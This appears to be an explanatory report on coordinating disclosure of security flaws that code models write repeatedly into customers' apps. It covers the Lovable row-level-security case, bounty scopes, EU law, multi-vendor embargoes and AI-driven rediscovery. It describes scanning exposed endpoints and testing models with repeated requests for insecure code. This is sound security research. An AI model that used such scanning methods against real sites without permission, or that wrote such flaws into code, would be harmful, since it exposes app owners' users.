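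*CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer's technical advisory on the flaw, adds two complications. The rules work on whole rows, so anyone allowed to see that a Tuesday slot is taken can also see the name and phone number in the same row, unless the site keeps them in a separate table. Also, Supabase turned on row-level security by default for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with database commands. A code model writes commands, so row-level security was probably off by default for its tables.

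The same reporter, Matt Palmer, gives the fullest account of events in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*. On 20 March 2025 he was looking at Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. A Lovable employee maintained it. By changing one request, Palmer retrieved the email addresses of about 500 users. When he posted about it on X, Lovable denied that there was a problem, then deleted its replies and temporarily took the site down.

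Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked whether other sites had the same flaw. They wrote a script that visited the homepage of each of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, noted where the page fetched its data, and requested every row from each source. By 21 March they had found 303 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) with inadequate rules, in 170 projects, or 10.3% of the total. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services. They had obtained the list of projects through the same flaw in the showcase itself.

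The 10.3% figure is not a recurrence rate. Its denominator includes any projects without a database, which could not have the flaw, and the script checked only homepages and never logged in. Both choices lower the figure. Showcase projects may also differ from the rest, and nobody outside Lovable could draw a representative sample.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt on 24 March but, by his account, never addressed the substance of his email. On 14 April an engineer at the software company Palantir, who had found the flaw independently, announced on X that he had "hacked" several sites from the showcase. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that this took him 47 minutes. The same day, Palmer and Low sent a formal notice to Lovable and, for the first time, to Supabase. They cited CERT/CC's guide and said they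 would publish after 45 days. The email shows that they chose this deadline themselves, though Albergotti attributes it to the US National Vulnerability Database. If they had counted from their first email, as CERT/CC does, the period would have ended on 5 May.

On 24 April Lovable released a new version with a security scan. The reporters objected that it checked only whether a table had row-level security, not whether the rules were right. Linkable's rules were wrong when they tested it again on 24 May. The site now restricted requests from logged-in users, but a request without login information got past every rule. They could add a record marked "paid" without paying. The reporters published on 29 May, 69 days after their first email. Palmer's timeline includes no response from Supabase and no messages to the owners of the 170 projects, although the reporters urged Lovable to notify its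 users.

Both reporters worked for Replit, which sells a competing product. Palmer said so in his first email, and Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, later accused Replit of attacking a smaller competitor that was overtaking it. The rivalry is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and its figures, which come only from the scan. It is a weaker reason to doubt the flaw itself, since the Palantir engineer also found it and Lovable has since described the same danger on its own website.

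### Lovable's position and what it changed

Lovable disputes the CVE record, arguing that each customer accepts "a responsibility over protecting the data of their application", according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). The Spanish copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still included that objection after an update in April 2026.

Lovable takes the same position in its *Terms of Service* (October 2025 version), under which customers own their apps and are "solely responsible" for reviewing whatever the AI produces. Lovable also warns that users who make similar requests may receive similar or identical output. That fairly describes how a recurring flaw spreads, although the warning seems to be about originality, not security.

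Its marketing was less cautious. In April 2025 Lovable told users on X that sites they built with it were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and that it would keep their apps safe even if they knew nothing about security. In the same thread it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti considers this contradiction a worse mistake than the flaw. It also makes the argument about customers' responsibility harder to accept, because customers who have just read that they don't need to know about security have little reason to arrange a review.

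Lovable's later changes also count against its position, because only the platform could make them. Lovable's *Secure Vibe Coding* (2025), published eleven days after the disclosure, describes an AI reviewer that examines the whole app and a scan before publication that uses Supabase's security adviser. The company conceded that it could not guarantee complete security and that the scan sometimes misses incorrect database settings. It also reported blocking about 1,200 private keys a day from going directly into customers' code.

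A year later, *How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026) announced a check that runs in 10 to 15 seconds whenever someone publishes an app and looks for missing row-level security and gaps in authorisation. Customers have to turn on automatic repair, and critical findings block publication only if an administrator has chosen that setting. The quick check does not look for logic errors in the app's own code. In early 2026 the researcher Taimur Khan had found such an error, which exposed the records of more than 18,000 users, in an education app from Lovable's showcase. Lovable again answered that users should take more care, according to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*.

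Lovable now also offers its own hosting, Lovable Cloud, and obtains the databases from Supabase on the customer's behalf. In 2025 it could say that the exposed database was in an account the customer had opened with another company. That argument is much weaker for apps on Lovable Cloud.

### Whether companies accept reports of insecure output

GitHub has the clearest rule among the developers of coding tools. Its assistant, Copilot, suggests code in an editor and can also work as an agent that proposes finished changes. GitHub's bug bounty, which pays researchers for reports, excludes the security of suggested code and reports that the agent "proposed insecure or incorrect code". But GitHub also tells researchers they are "welcome to report any vulnerable patterns" and gives a separate email address for doing so. Someone whose job is to read such reports would receive the researcher's, though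 she would not be paid for it.

Anthropic's rule is less explicit. Its bounty policy of 7 May 2026 covers only "our infrastructure and code" and excludes "model content and responses", giving jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. The policy doesn't mention insecure code, but a generated function is a model response, so the exclusion very likely applies. Anthropic takes reports of safety issues and "similar concerns" at another address, which is probably the best one available for a recurring flaw.

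OpenAI excluded model safety issues from a 2024 version of its security bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its newer programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), concentrates on hijacked agents and similar abuse, but OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". If the researcher's tests show that one added instruction or one changed default removes the flaw, she should put that at the top of her report. OpenAI also requires some agent-hijacking attacks to work at least half the time, so it already accepts reports that depend on a rate, although her 40% would fall short of that threshold.

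Microsoft and Google set similar limits on their AI bounties. In early 2026, Microsoft's bounty for its office assistant excluded "vulnerabilities in user-created content or applications" and agents that users had designed insecurely. According to SecurityWeek, Google's AI bounty of October 2025 directs content-related issues to the feedback button inside each product.

The platforms differ more in which reports they accept. Lovable's page *Reporting security issues* restricts its programme to flaws in Lovable's own product and infrastructure, and sends people elsewhere to report abusive apps. A booking site with a careless access rule fits neither category. A directory entry, *Lovable VDP*, lists the domain that hosts customers' apps as out of scope and gives a response time of 54 days, which is longer than CERT/CC's entire disclosure period. Bubble, an older service for building apps without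 code, takes almost the opposite approach. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that could affect "all or a substantial number of applications hosted by Bubble". A platform can evidently accept reports about a shared cause without handling every mistake its customers make.

An out-of-scope report can still be worth sending, though the researcher loses the reward and possibly the promised reply time and the safe harbour (the company's commitment not to sue people who follow its rules). Lovable's terms also forbid using automated tools on its services without written permission, so she should ask before running fifty requests through the platform.

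Secrecy conditions need more care, because they can stop her from telling anyone else. Anthropic asks reporters not to disclose a vulnerability to any third party until it gives written permission. Read strictly, that would prevent her from warning the platform or the shopkeeper. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* softens this condition by telling researchers to report a flaw that affects several AI services to each service separately, and by leaving them free to report similar flaws elsewhere. She would still do well to name all her recipients in the first message, before she accepts anyone's terms.

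Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software, often with AI. In those cases the company is the finder and someone else is the vendor. Neither policy covers a flaw that the company's own model wrote into someone else's program.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

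The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, treats a product's manufacturer as the responsible party. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A business owner who has a platform build a phone app and then offers it to customers would therefore be its manufacturer, even if they had never read the code.

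Most generated websites fall outside the Act, however. The European Commission finalised its guidance in July 2026, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app people download and install is a product, but a web application they use only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product. So the shopkeeper's booking site is not covered on its own. If he also offers a phone app that can't take bookings without the site's server code, that code may count as part of the app. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the test is whether the product would be unable to perform one of its functions without the code. The sites in the Lovable case ran in a browser and would mostly be exempt even now.

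For software that does qualify, the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national incident response team. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, these reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties follow in December 2027.

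"Actively exploited" means that there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. The researcher's own tests don't meet that definition, so a recurrence rate of 40% does not by itself oblige anyone to notify the authorities. Evidence of a real attack does, whoever supplies it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or a news story starts the reporting deadline just as an internal discovery would, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. If the researcher writes to the owner of an installable app, she should therefore state plainly whether she has such evidence, because he may have 24 hours to file a notice under a law he doesn't know about.

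The Act's requirements for the company behind the model are less clear. A business that sells an installable code editor is the editor's manufacturer, and the remote model the editor depends on may count as part of the product. But Article 14 concerns a vulnerability "contained in the product", and the missing path check is in the shopkeeper's app. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, reports that commercially licensed source code is within scope. This raises the question of whether a platform that sells generated code is supplying a product of its own. TechInformed notes that the Commission's guidance is nonbinding, so the courts may have to decide.

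From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. This works well for a shared zip library, but a generated unpacking function has no maintainer, and it is debatable whether the model's developer counts as its maker. For now, the Act says the owner of an installable app must report a flaw once attackers are using it, but nobody has a comparable duty for the model that produced the flaw.

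### Is the vendor the owner or whoever sets the default?

Ordinary practice supports Lovable's argument. Albergotti observes that liability for security has always rested with online services rather than the tools used to make them. The owner also knows what the app is meant to do, which the platform does not. Everyone should be able to read a table of restaurant reviews, while a table of bookings should be private, and even a perfect model would have to ask the owner who should have access to each one.

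But an owner can take this responsibility only if he knows there is a decision to make. The shopkeeper has probably never heard of row-level security. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said nobody can expect novices to audit low-level security settings. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the case supports him, because Lovable's own showcase and a site that one of its employees maintained both lacked adequate rules. Even if all 170 owners had repaired their projects in March, the platform could still have produced more flawed projects in April.

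On the opposing view, whoever sets the default is the vendor. The strongest evidence for this in the Lovable case is that no customer chose the design that connects browsers directly to the database. Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that the best practice is to keep users away from the database, and that the odds of getting direct access right are "extremely low".

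A platform can also make every table private at the start without knowing which ones should be public. When row-level security is on and a table has no rules, the database returns none of its rows to ordinary visitors. The owner then sees a broken page and asks for a repair, whereas he might never notice a leak. The model may repair the page by writing a rule that lets everyone in, so private defaults don't fully solve the problem.

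Some exposure involves no faulty code. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security company Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Many were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, and some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Reporting such a setting to the platform, which could reverse it, would be more efficient than writing to thousands of owners.

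This second view also has a weakness, because several parties set defaults. Supabase chose how new tables behave, Lovable chose the architecture, and the model's developer chose the training that makes the model more likely to write one rule than another. The argument, if extended far enough, would treat anyone who has published an insecure tutorial as a vendor. A platform differs from a tutorial's author because it has a continuing relationship with each customer and can change what they all receive. It still can't repair an app that a customer has moved to another host.

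ISO/IEC defines a vendor as the party responsible for remediating a vulnerability. A recurring flaw needs two remedies, so it can have two vendors. The program's owner is responsible for fixing the program, and whichever company controls the model, instruction or setting that produces the flaw is responsible for fixing that. Lovable was right that its customers had responsibilities, but it still had its own. Replit's *Shared responsibility model* divides the work in roughly this way, making the company responsible for the platform and for "secure defaults", and customers responsible for the contents of their applications.

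### Choosing the recipients

A workable rule is to send the report on the recurring flaw to the party whose own change would stop the flaw from appearing when someone repeats the test. The tests from the previous stage usually show who that is. Under the same rule, the owner of each program with a confirmed instance receives a separate report about that program alone.

| Result of the tests | Main recipient | Who else should know |
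|---|---|---|
| The flaw appears through the platform but not when the model gets the same requests directly | Platform | Owners of confirmed instances |
| The flaw appears both ways, and safe alternatives were available to the model | Model developer | The platform, which can add an instruction or check sooner; owners of confirmed instances |
| The flaw follows the default of one library or database | Supplier of that library or database | The platform that relies on the default; owners of confirmed instances |
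| The flaw appears in one program and the model does not repeat it | Owner | Nobody, unless the owner asks for help |

When the results are mixed, the platform is usually the best first recipient, since it can reach its customers and change its product without waiting for the model's developer. By this rule, Palmer and Low were right to begin with Lovable. They could have included Supabase in March instead of 24 days later, because one of the relevant defaults was Supabase's. They could also have written to the owners of the 170 projects, the only people who could correct their access rules while Lovable stayed silent.

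A refusal doesn't prove that the researcher chose the wrong recipient. Lovable was the right company to receive a bounty report about a flaw in its own platform, but in early 2026 it closed the report without escalating it, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. The researcher should ask the recipient what change it could make and then judge the answer.

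The person reporting the flaw has probably chosen the wrong recipient if it can't name any change that would alter the test result, or if it offers to fix only the example in her report. A shopkeeper who repairs his upload page has done all he can, but a platform that repairs only that page and closes the case has treated one example as the whole problem. Lovable made this mistake with Linkable when it first responded by taking down one site. A third sign is that the model's developer sends her to the platform, the platform sends her to its customer, and the customer sends her back to the platform. She should then send the whole correspondence to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

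If a recipient makes a change and the flaw continues at the same rate, the person who reported it should find out why before taking the report to someone else. For example, Lovable's April scan left badly written rules in place, but Lovable was still the company best able to improve the scan. If a platform has rewritten its instructions and templates and the model still leaves out the path check, however, the report should go to the model's developer, with the failed attempts attached as evidence.

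## Coordinating when several models produce the same flaw

The researcher's report covers only the code model behind the booking site. Other companies' models may leave out the same path check. If so, reporting the flaw to one developer won't protect their customers. She can test for this by sending her fifty requests to several more models.

### Evidence that models share flaws

There is already some evidence that different models produce the same flaws. In July 2026, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* compared ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini on three Python scripts that an office worker might want. One script collects product names and prices from web pages, one sends emails from a template, and one sorts new files into folders. All three assistants received the same requests and wrote each script once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then reviewed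 the nine scripts and merged its 45 findings into 17 types of weakness.

Nine of the 17 types appeared in code from all three products, and five more in code from two. For example, every web script fetched whatever address the user supplied, which could let an attacker reach machines inside a company's network. Every file-sorting script took folder names from a settings file without checking where they led, which is the same weakness as the zip library's in another setting. The other three types each appeared in code from only one product. One of them may be the unused code in Copilot's web script, which could mislead someone trying to patch it.

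This was a small study, and its design makes the products look more alike than they may be. Claude Code could list at most five findings per script and listed five every time, so each product had exactly 15 findings before merging, and none could look much safer than the others. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and a second run might have produced different code. The totals for the three products (13, 14 and 12 types) add up to 39, although the reported overlaps require 40. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so the three products may not represent three independent models.

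The overlap is easier to believe because larger tests also found it. The five models Churilov tested all invented the same 104 package names, and Kordonsky and colleagues could predict many of one model's flaws from another model's table. The cross-model study's explanation, that models converge on similar ways of building the same tool, is plausible, but nine scripts can't show why the overlap happens.

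### Which developers to tell

Suppose the researcher tests five models from different developers, and the path check is missing from 20, 17, 9, 2 and 0 of the fifty programs each model writes. She should report to the first four developers. The fourth is included because the number of flawed programs also depends on how much code a model writes. A model with a 4% recurrence rate produces as many flawed programs as one with a 40% rate if it writes ten times as many programs overall.

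The fifth result, 0 out of 50, doesn't prove that the model is safe, because by the Wilson formula the true rate could still be up to about 7%. The model's developer could still use the test, but the researcher can wait until publication to send it, since every extra recipient could leak it.

Someone who finds the flaw can't rely on the first developer they notify to tell the others. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

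A fix at one company can put other companies' customers at greater risk. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) warn that publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products. This is easy to exploit with code models, because anyone who reads that one model now checks archive paths can ask competing models to write the same function and see whether their code includes the check.

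### The existing procedure for many vendors

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, wrote its guidelines because the ISO standards mostly assume one reporter and one vendor. ISO and IEC later addressed the same gap in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895 (2022).

Under TR 5895, if one vendor owns the faulty technology, that vendor leads the work. There is no such leader for flaws in a common standard, a popular library or an abandoned component, or for "vulnerabilities that are naturally induced by so far widely accepted development methodology". A flaw that several code models produce fits this last description well, because asking a model for code is now an ordinary way to develop software. ISO and IEC published the report in June 2022, before most people used code models, so they presumably had human habits in mind.

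Coordination starts with finding out who is affected. FIRST recommends that, before any report arrives, vendors track the outside components they use and get to know their peers, the other suppliers at the same level of the supply chain. A coordinator can also consult its own directory of vendors. For code models, the researcher's test largely identifies who is affected.

Notification then goes out in stages, first to the vendors who have to write a fix, then to those who build on their products, then to security companies that can prepare ways to detect attacks, and finally to the public. FIRST leaves the parties to negotiate the intervals between stages. For the missing path check, a sensible order would be the four model developers, then the app-building platforms that use their models, then the makers of code scanners. The shopkeeper doesn't have to wait for any of them, because the researcher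 can tell him that his upload page lacks a path check without mentioning that the model repeats the mistake.

The vendors also need a common publication date, because a vendor that publishes early exposes the others' customers. For cases with too many vendors to keep a secret reliably, FIRST describes a compromise in which someone announces the affected products, the worst possible effect and where the advisory will appear, but not the type of flaw. OpenSSL, the project behind a widely used encryption library, gave this kind of notice on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for several serious flaws.

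Such a notice would be hard to write for a recurring flaw. If it names the function, anyone can ask the models to write that function and look for the mistake, but if it names only the models, program owners learn nothing that helps them prepare.

Any party can break the embargo. A vendor may publish by accident, or a coordinator's deadline may run out. According to FIRST, a finder may also go public because there are too many vulnerable vendors for one person to handle. The risk rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is 95% for five recipients, about 60% for fifty and practically zero for a thousand.

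FIRST advises vendors to respond to a leak by finding out exactly what has become public, giving the fix priority and issuing an interim advisory with whatever protection is available. It adds that groups sharing this kind of information could expel a member who leaks it. A developer is unlikely to retrain a model within days, but a platform can add an instruction or an automatic check much sooner. The researcher should therefore write the interim advice before she notifies anyone. In this case, the advice might consist of a sentence to add to any request for unpacking code, along with the malicious archive for testing the result.

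### Why earlier cases were workable

The best-known multi-vendor case concerns the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. An attacker could send forged answers to a DNS server and direct its users to the wrong site. Sending each query from an unpredictable port number makes this harder, because the attacker has to guess the port. According to FIRST, the DNS program djbdns had done this since 1999, and people had stressed its importance on public mailing lists, but many other DNS programs still lacked the protection in 2008. After someone demonstrated a practical attack that year, suppliers widely adopted the protection, and many released their patches on the same day, 8 July.

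Two things made this possible. All the programs followed one published protocol, so one description of the flaw and one remedy applied to every supplier. The suppliers of DNS software were also few and well known, so someone could list and contact them. But both had been true since 1999. FIRST uses the case as an example of poor communication between peers.

A recent case is closer to the zip example. In November 2026, CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* described the same mistake in several archive tools, packaging systems and other programs. These programs compared file names byte by byte, so they treated "ß" and "ss" as different, while Apple's file system can treat them as the same. An attacker could use the alternative spelling to get past a program's check and overwrite a file that the program was supposed to protect. Several suppliers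 have assigned their own CVE identifiers and issued their own patches. All the repairs had to match the behaviour of Apple's file system, so each supplier could test its repair against a fixed standard.

Model developers have some of what these suppliers had, while the owners of generated programs have almost none of it.

| What coordination relies on | Model developers | Owners of generated programs |
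|---|---|---|
| A shared component or specification | None that governs the code their models write | None; each program has its own version of the function |
| A list of the parties | Easy to compile for the large developers, harder for small ones | None, except the customer records of individual platforms |
| A contact for security reports | Usually public | Often only a general email address |
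| The ability to prepare and test a fix | Yes | Often only with the platform's help |

No specification tells a model how to write an unpacking function, so each developer has to find its own remedy. The researcher's test can partly make up for this. If all four developers run the same requests and the same malicious archive, they can agree on what counts as repaired even though their methods differ. She should give them all of these requests but keep some new ones back, so that a developer can't pass by training the model on the exact wording.

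When anyone can download and run a model, its developer often doesn't know who uses it, so the list should also include services that host such models for others.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

People have been trying to adapt disclosure to machine learning for several years. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, the CERT/CC researchers Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used a thought experiment to ask how existing vulnerability management would have to change if flaws in machine-learning systems received identifiers.

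Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, proposed a process for reporting AI flaws in general, including ones that are not security vulnerabilities. AI Village, a group of security researchers, describes this process as untested in its *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, and set out to test parts of it at its second Generative Red Team event. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents describing what a model was for, submitted statistically valid reports of its failures, and could take disputes to an independent panel. This is encouraging for a finder whose evidence is a 40% recurrence rate, but four competing developers have not agreed to a shared set of rules in advance, as everyone at the event had.

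A 2024 workshop led to another paper by Longpre and co-authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The participants wanted standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. For flaws that transfer from one model to another, where a report to a single company leaves the others exposed, the paper proposes a central body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, to pass reports to everyone affected. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, called this "a brilliant idea", though it would probably gain business from more disclosure programmes.

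FLARE-AI, a system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, turns much of this into a working form. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while preparing it. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Those who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company, and the forms surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields.

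A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required. The reporter can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the system send it to the recipients she selects from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. When she names a model, the system suggests its developer and other suitable recipients.

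For the missing path check, she would answer no, yes and no, and name all four models. The compulsory fields don't cover how often a flaw occurs, so she would put the recurrence rates and her test in the optional fields for statistical evidence and steps to reproduce the problem. She should also give each model's version and how she accessed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information because customers use one model through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on its own website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' tools, such as Cursor.

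The form may still not suit a flaw that several models share. Some researchers who tried early versions were unsure whether to select every affected model or indicate in some other way how widespread the flaw was. Longpre and colleagues also defer the study of flaws that spread through shared training data, although such data is a likely reason for several models to write the same insecure function.

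### What organisations had adopted by late 2026

The most useful development for the researcher is the link between FLARE-AI and VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerability reports. Carnegie Mellon University announced the link in July 2026. When VINCE receives a report about an AI flaw, CERT/CC reviews it with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team. If they think the case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build models into their products. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish a vulnerability note.

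Lauren McIlvenny, who directs the technical side of threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the FLARE-AI team, says that someone who notices a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products have the same weakness. That is a good reason to involve CERT/CC, which can check and has long experience with similar cases in ordinary software. A flaw in code that models write for other people would still be unusual for CERT/CC, because the vulnerable products belong to neither the model developers nor the companies that build on their models.

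Several organisations have committed to receiving reports from FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. ISO and IEC are developing a standard for reporting AI incidents. If the standard defines "incident" as FLARE-AI does, as an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy, it may not cover a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

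Two other initiatives in 2026 dealt with the growing number of flaws that AI finds. The US government set up a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the official promises were overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. OpenAI published a five-stage response plan, drawn from work on the programming language PHP. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That rule is reasonable for PHP, but a function that four models write separately has no maintainer to make that decision.

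### When to bring in a coordinator

If only one developer's model has the flaw and the developer responds, the researcher probably doesn't need a coordinator, which would be another organisation that could leak the flaw or slow things down. She should bring one in once her tests find the flaw in a second developer's model, or if a developer doesn't reply or denies that insecure output is a vulnerability. The best time is before she writes to any developer, to avoid an argument over secrecy conditions such as Anthropic's. If several coordinators become involved, FIRST recommends choosing one as the lead, because confusion between them can cause an early disclosure.

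She should ask for specific help:

- to repeat the test on a few of the models, so that the developers don't have to take one outsider's word for it;
- to contact developers and hosting services that she has missed;
- to propose one publication date and tell every party who else has accepted it;
- to pass technical questions between developers who won't talk to each other directly;
- to give an early answer if it intends to decline the case.

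The fourth request may be the most valuable, because competitors may hesitate to show each other how often their models write insecure code. A coordinator can receive each developer's results in confidence and tell the others only whether that developer will be ready by the agreed date.

As a coordinator, CERT/CC can set a disclosure date and publish without a developer's agreement, but it can't make the developer retrain a model or change the model's instructions. It can offer an opinion when a developer and a finder disagree about whether something is a vulnerability, but either of them can ignore it.

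CERT/CC must also identify people before it can contact them. The app stores had lists in the Android case, but no similar list exists for the programs that the four models wrote, so CERT/CC would depend on the app-building platforms' customer records.

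## Deciding how long to keep the flaw secret

If a coordinator takes the researcher's case, it will propose a publication date, and the researcher has to decide how late a date she can accept. A later date gives the model developers and platforms more time to respond. But that time is useful only while no attacker knows that the models leave out the path check. The usual periods of 45 and 90 days are based on the assumption that attackers won't know for most of that time.

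### What the waiting time is for

An embargo lets the people who can protect users start work before attackers know there is a flaw to look for. Red Hat says its embargoes end on an agreed date, when the details and the fix appear together. If the news leaks earlier, Red Hat publishes immediately so that its customers at least know about the risk.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, show how much work that period can involve. Both could let an outsider run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first report of a working attack to 11 August and the patches to 21 October, 71 days later. The flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses, and a careless fix could have broken extensions that other people maintain. OpenAI's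 *Patch the Planet* adds that companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the announcement. If someone had published the details in August, attackers could have used them for weeks before any patch existed.

The same 71 days of secrecy are worth much less if an attacker finds the flaw in the second week. Secrecy no longer protects anyone from that attacker, and owners who might have switched off the affected feature don't know they should. The value of an embargo is roughly the harm that the preparations can prevent, multiplied by the chance that the secret lasts until they are finished.

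AI can lower that chance in two ways. Many people can use AI tools to search the same program and find the same bug. And because a code model keeps writing the same flaw, many people can come across it in different programs. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about searches of single programs.

### Duplicate reports during embargoes

Open-source maintainers discussed the problem in the spring of 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list. On 28 April one of them, Jeremy Stanley, wrote that he was tempted to treat anything a researcher found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. The next day Lang (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that he and his colleagues at Red Hat were already receiving reports of the same flaw from several independent groups before its embargo ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel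 developer, said that the kernel's developers received duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once, the only such figure in the discussion.

These people handle the reports themselves, so their accounts are credible, but their evidence is rough. Neither Lang nor Kroah-Hartman gave a count, and Bagnall did not give a time period, which matters because a bug is more likely to be reported again within a year than within a month.

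One participant, a company called ROI AI, had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If the project had confirmed all twelve as new, this would have been a counterexample, because at Samba's duplicate rate the chance of twelve bugs without a duplicate is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. But Bachmeyer, another participant, pointed out that many maintainers have stopped replying to reports that look machine-made, so the lack of objections is very weak evidence that the bugs were new.

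Bachmeyer also made the fullest argument against embargoes. Working in secret has drawbacks that can delay the patch. An honest second finder sends the maintainer a duplicate report, which shows that the secret is weakening, but an attacker who finds the flaw sends nothing, so the maintainer goes on guarding a secret that no longer exists. Bachmeyer concluded that projects should refuse embargoes for flaws found with language models and write the patch in public, which is faster. ROI AI, by contrast, considered publishing vulnerability reports careless because it puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers.

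Many projects have kept embargoes but made them short. Openwall publishes statistics for the private list on which Linux distributions prepare their updates. The list received 139 reports from January to October 2026, all under embargo. The median embargo lasted 6.73 days and the average 8.62. Embargoes for BIND, a widely used DNS server, lasted less than two days in every case listed for the first half of the year. These figures cover only the time after a project tells the distributions, so the whole period of secrecy was often longer.

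Some embargoes on the list ended almost at once. On 7 May someone reported Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that gave ordinary users full control of a machine on all major distributions. The planned embargo was five days, but the details were public four hours after the report. A week later, a flaw in the kernel's checks on which programs may inspect others was due to be disclosed on 20 May but became public in less than three and a half hours. The longest embargo of the period, at almost 58 days, protected a report that was labelled "AI slop" when it was eventually published, so the length of an embargo can evidently have little to do with how dangerous the flaw is.

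### How the PHP secret came out

In the best-documented example of rediscovery, three organisations reported the more serious PHP flaw within two weeks, after about two years in which no one had demonstrated an attack. A PHP developer had noticed signs of the flaw in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it, and work on a repair stalled. The security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026. According to the PHP Foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz sent further ways to attack it on 24 August.

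The first two reports may be less independent than they look, because Calif was working in an OpenAI programme and, Zorz reports, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz's report is better evidence that the secret was weak.

Other people needed only a hint to find the flaws. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) recounts that someone told the security company Chainguard that a PHP bug was coming, without giving details, and its staff found the same bugs that night with a frontier model. She adds that each new finder is another party who can leak. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online, and PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after they announced the change, Calif mistakenly posted a video of the attack. The next morning, Chainguard shipped the fix more than six hours before everyone else.

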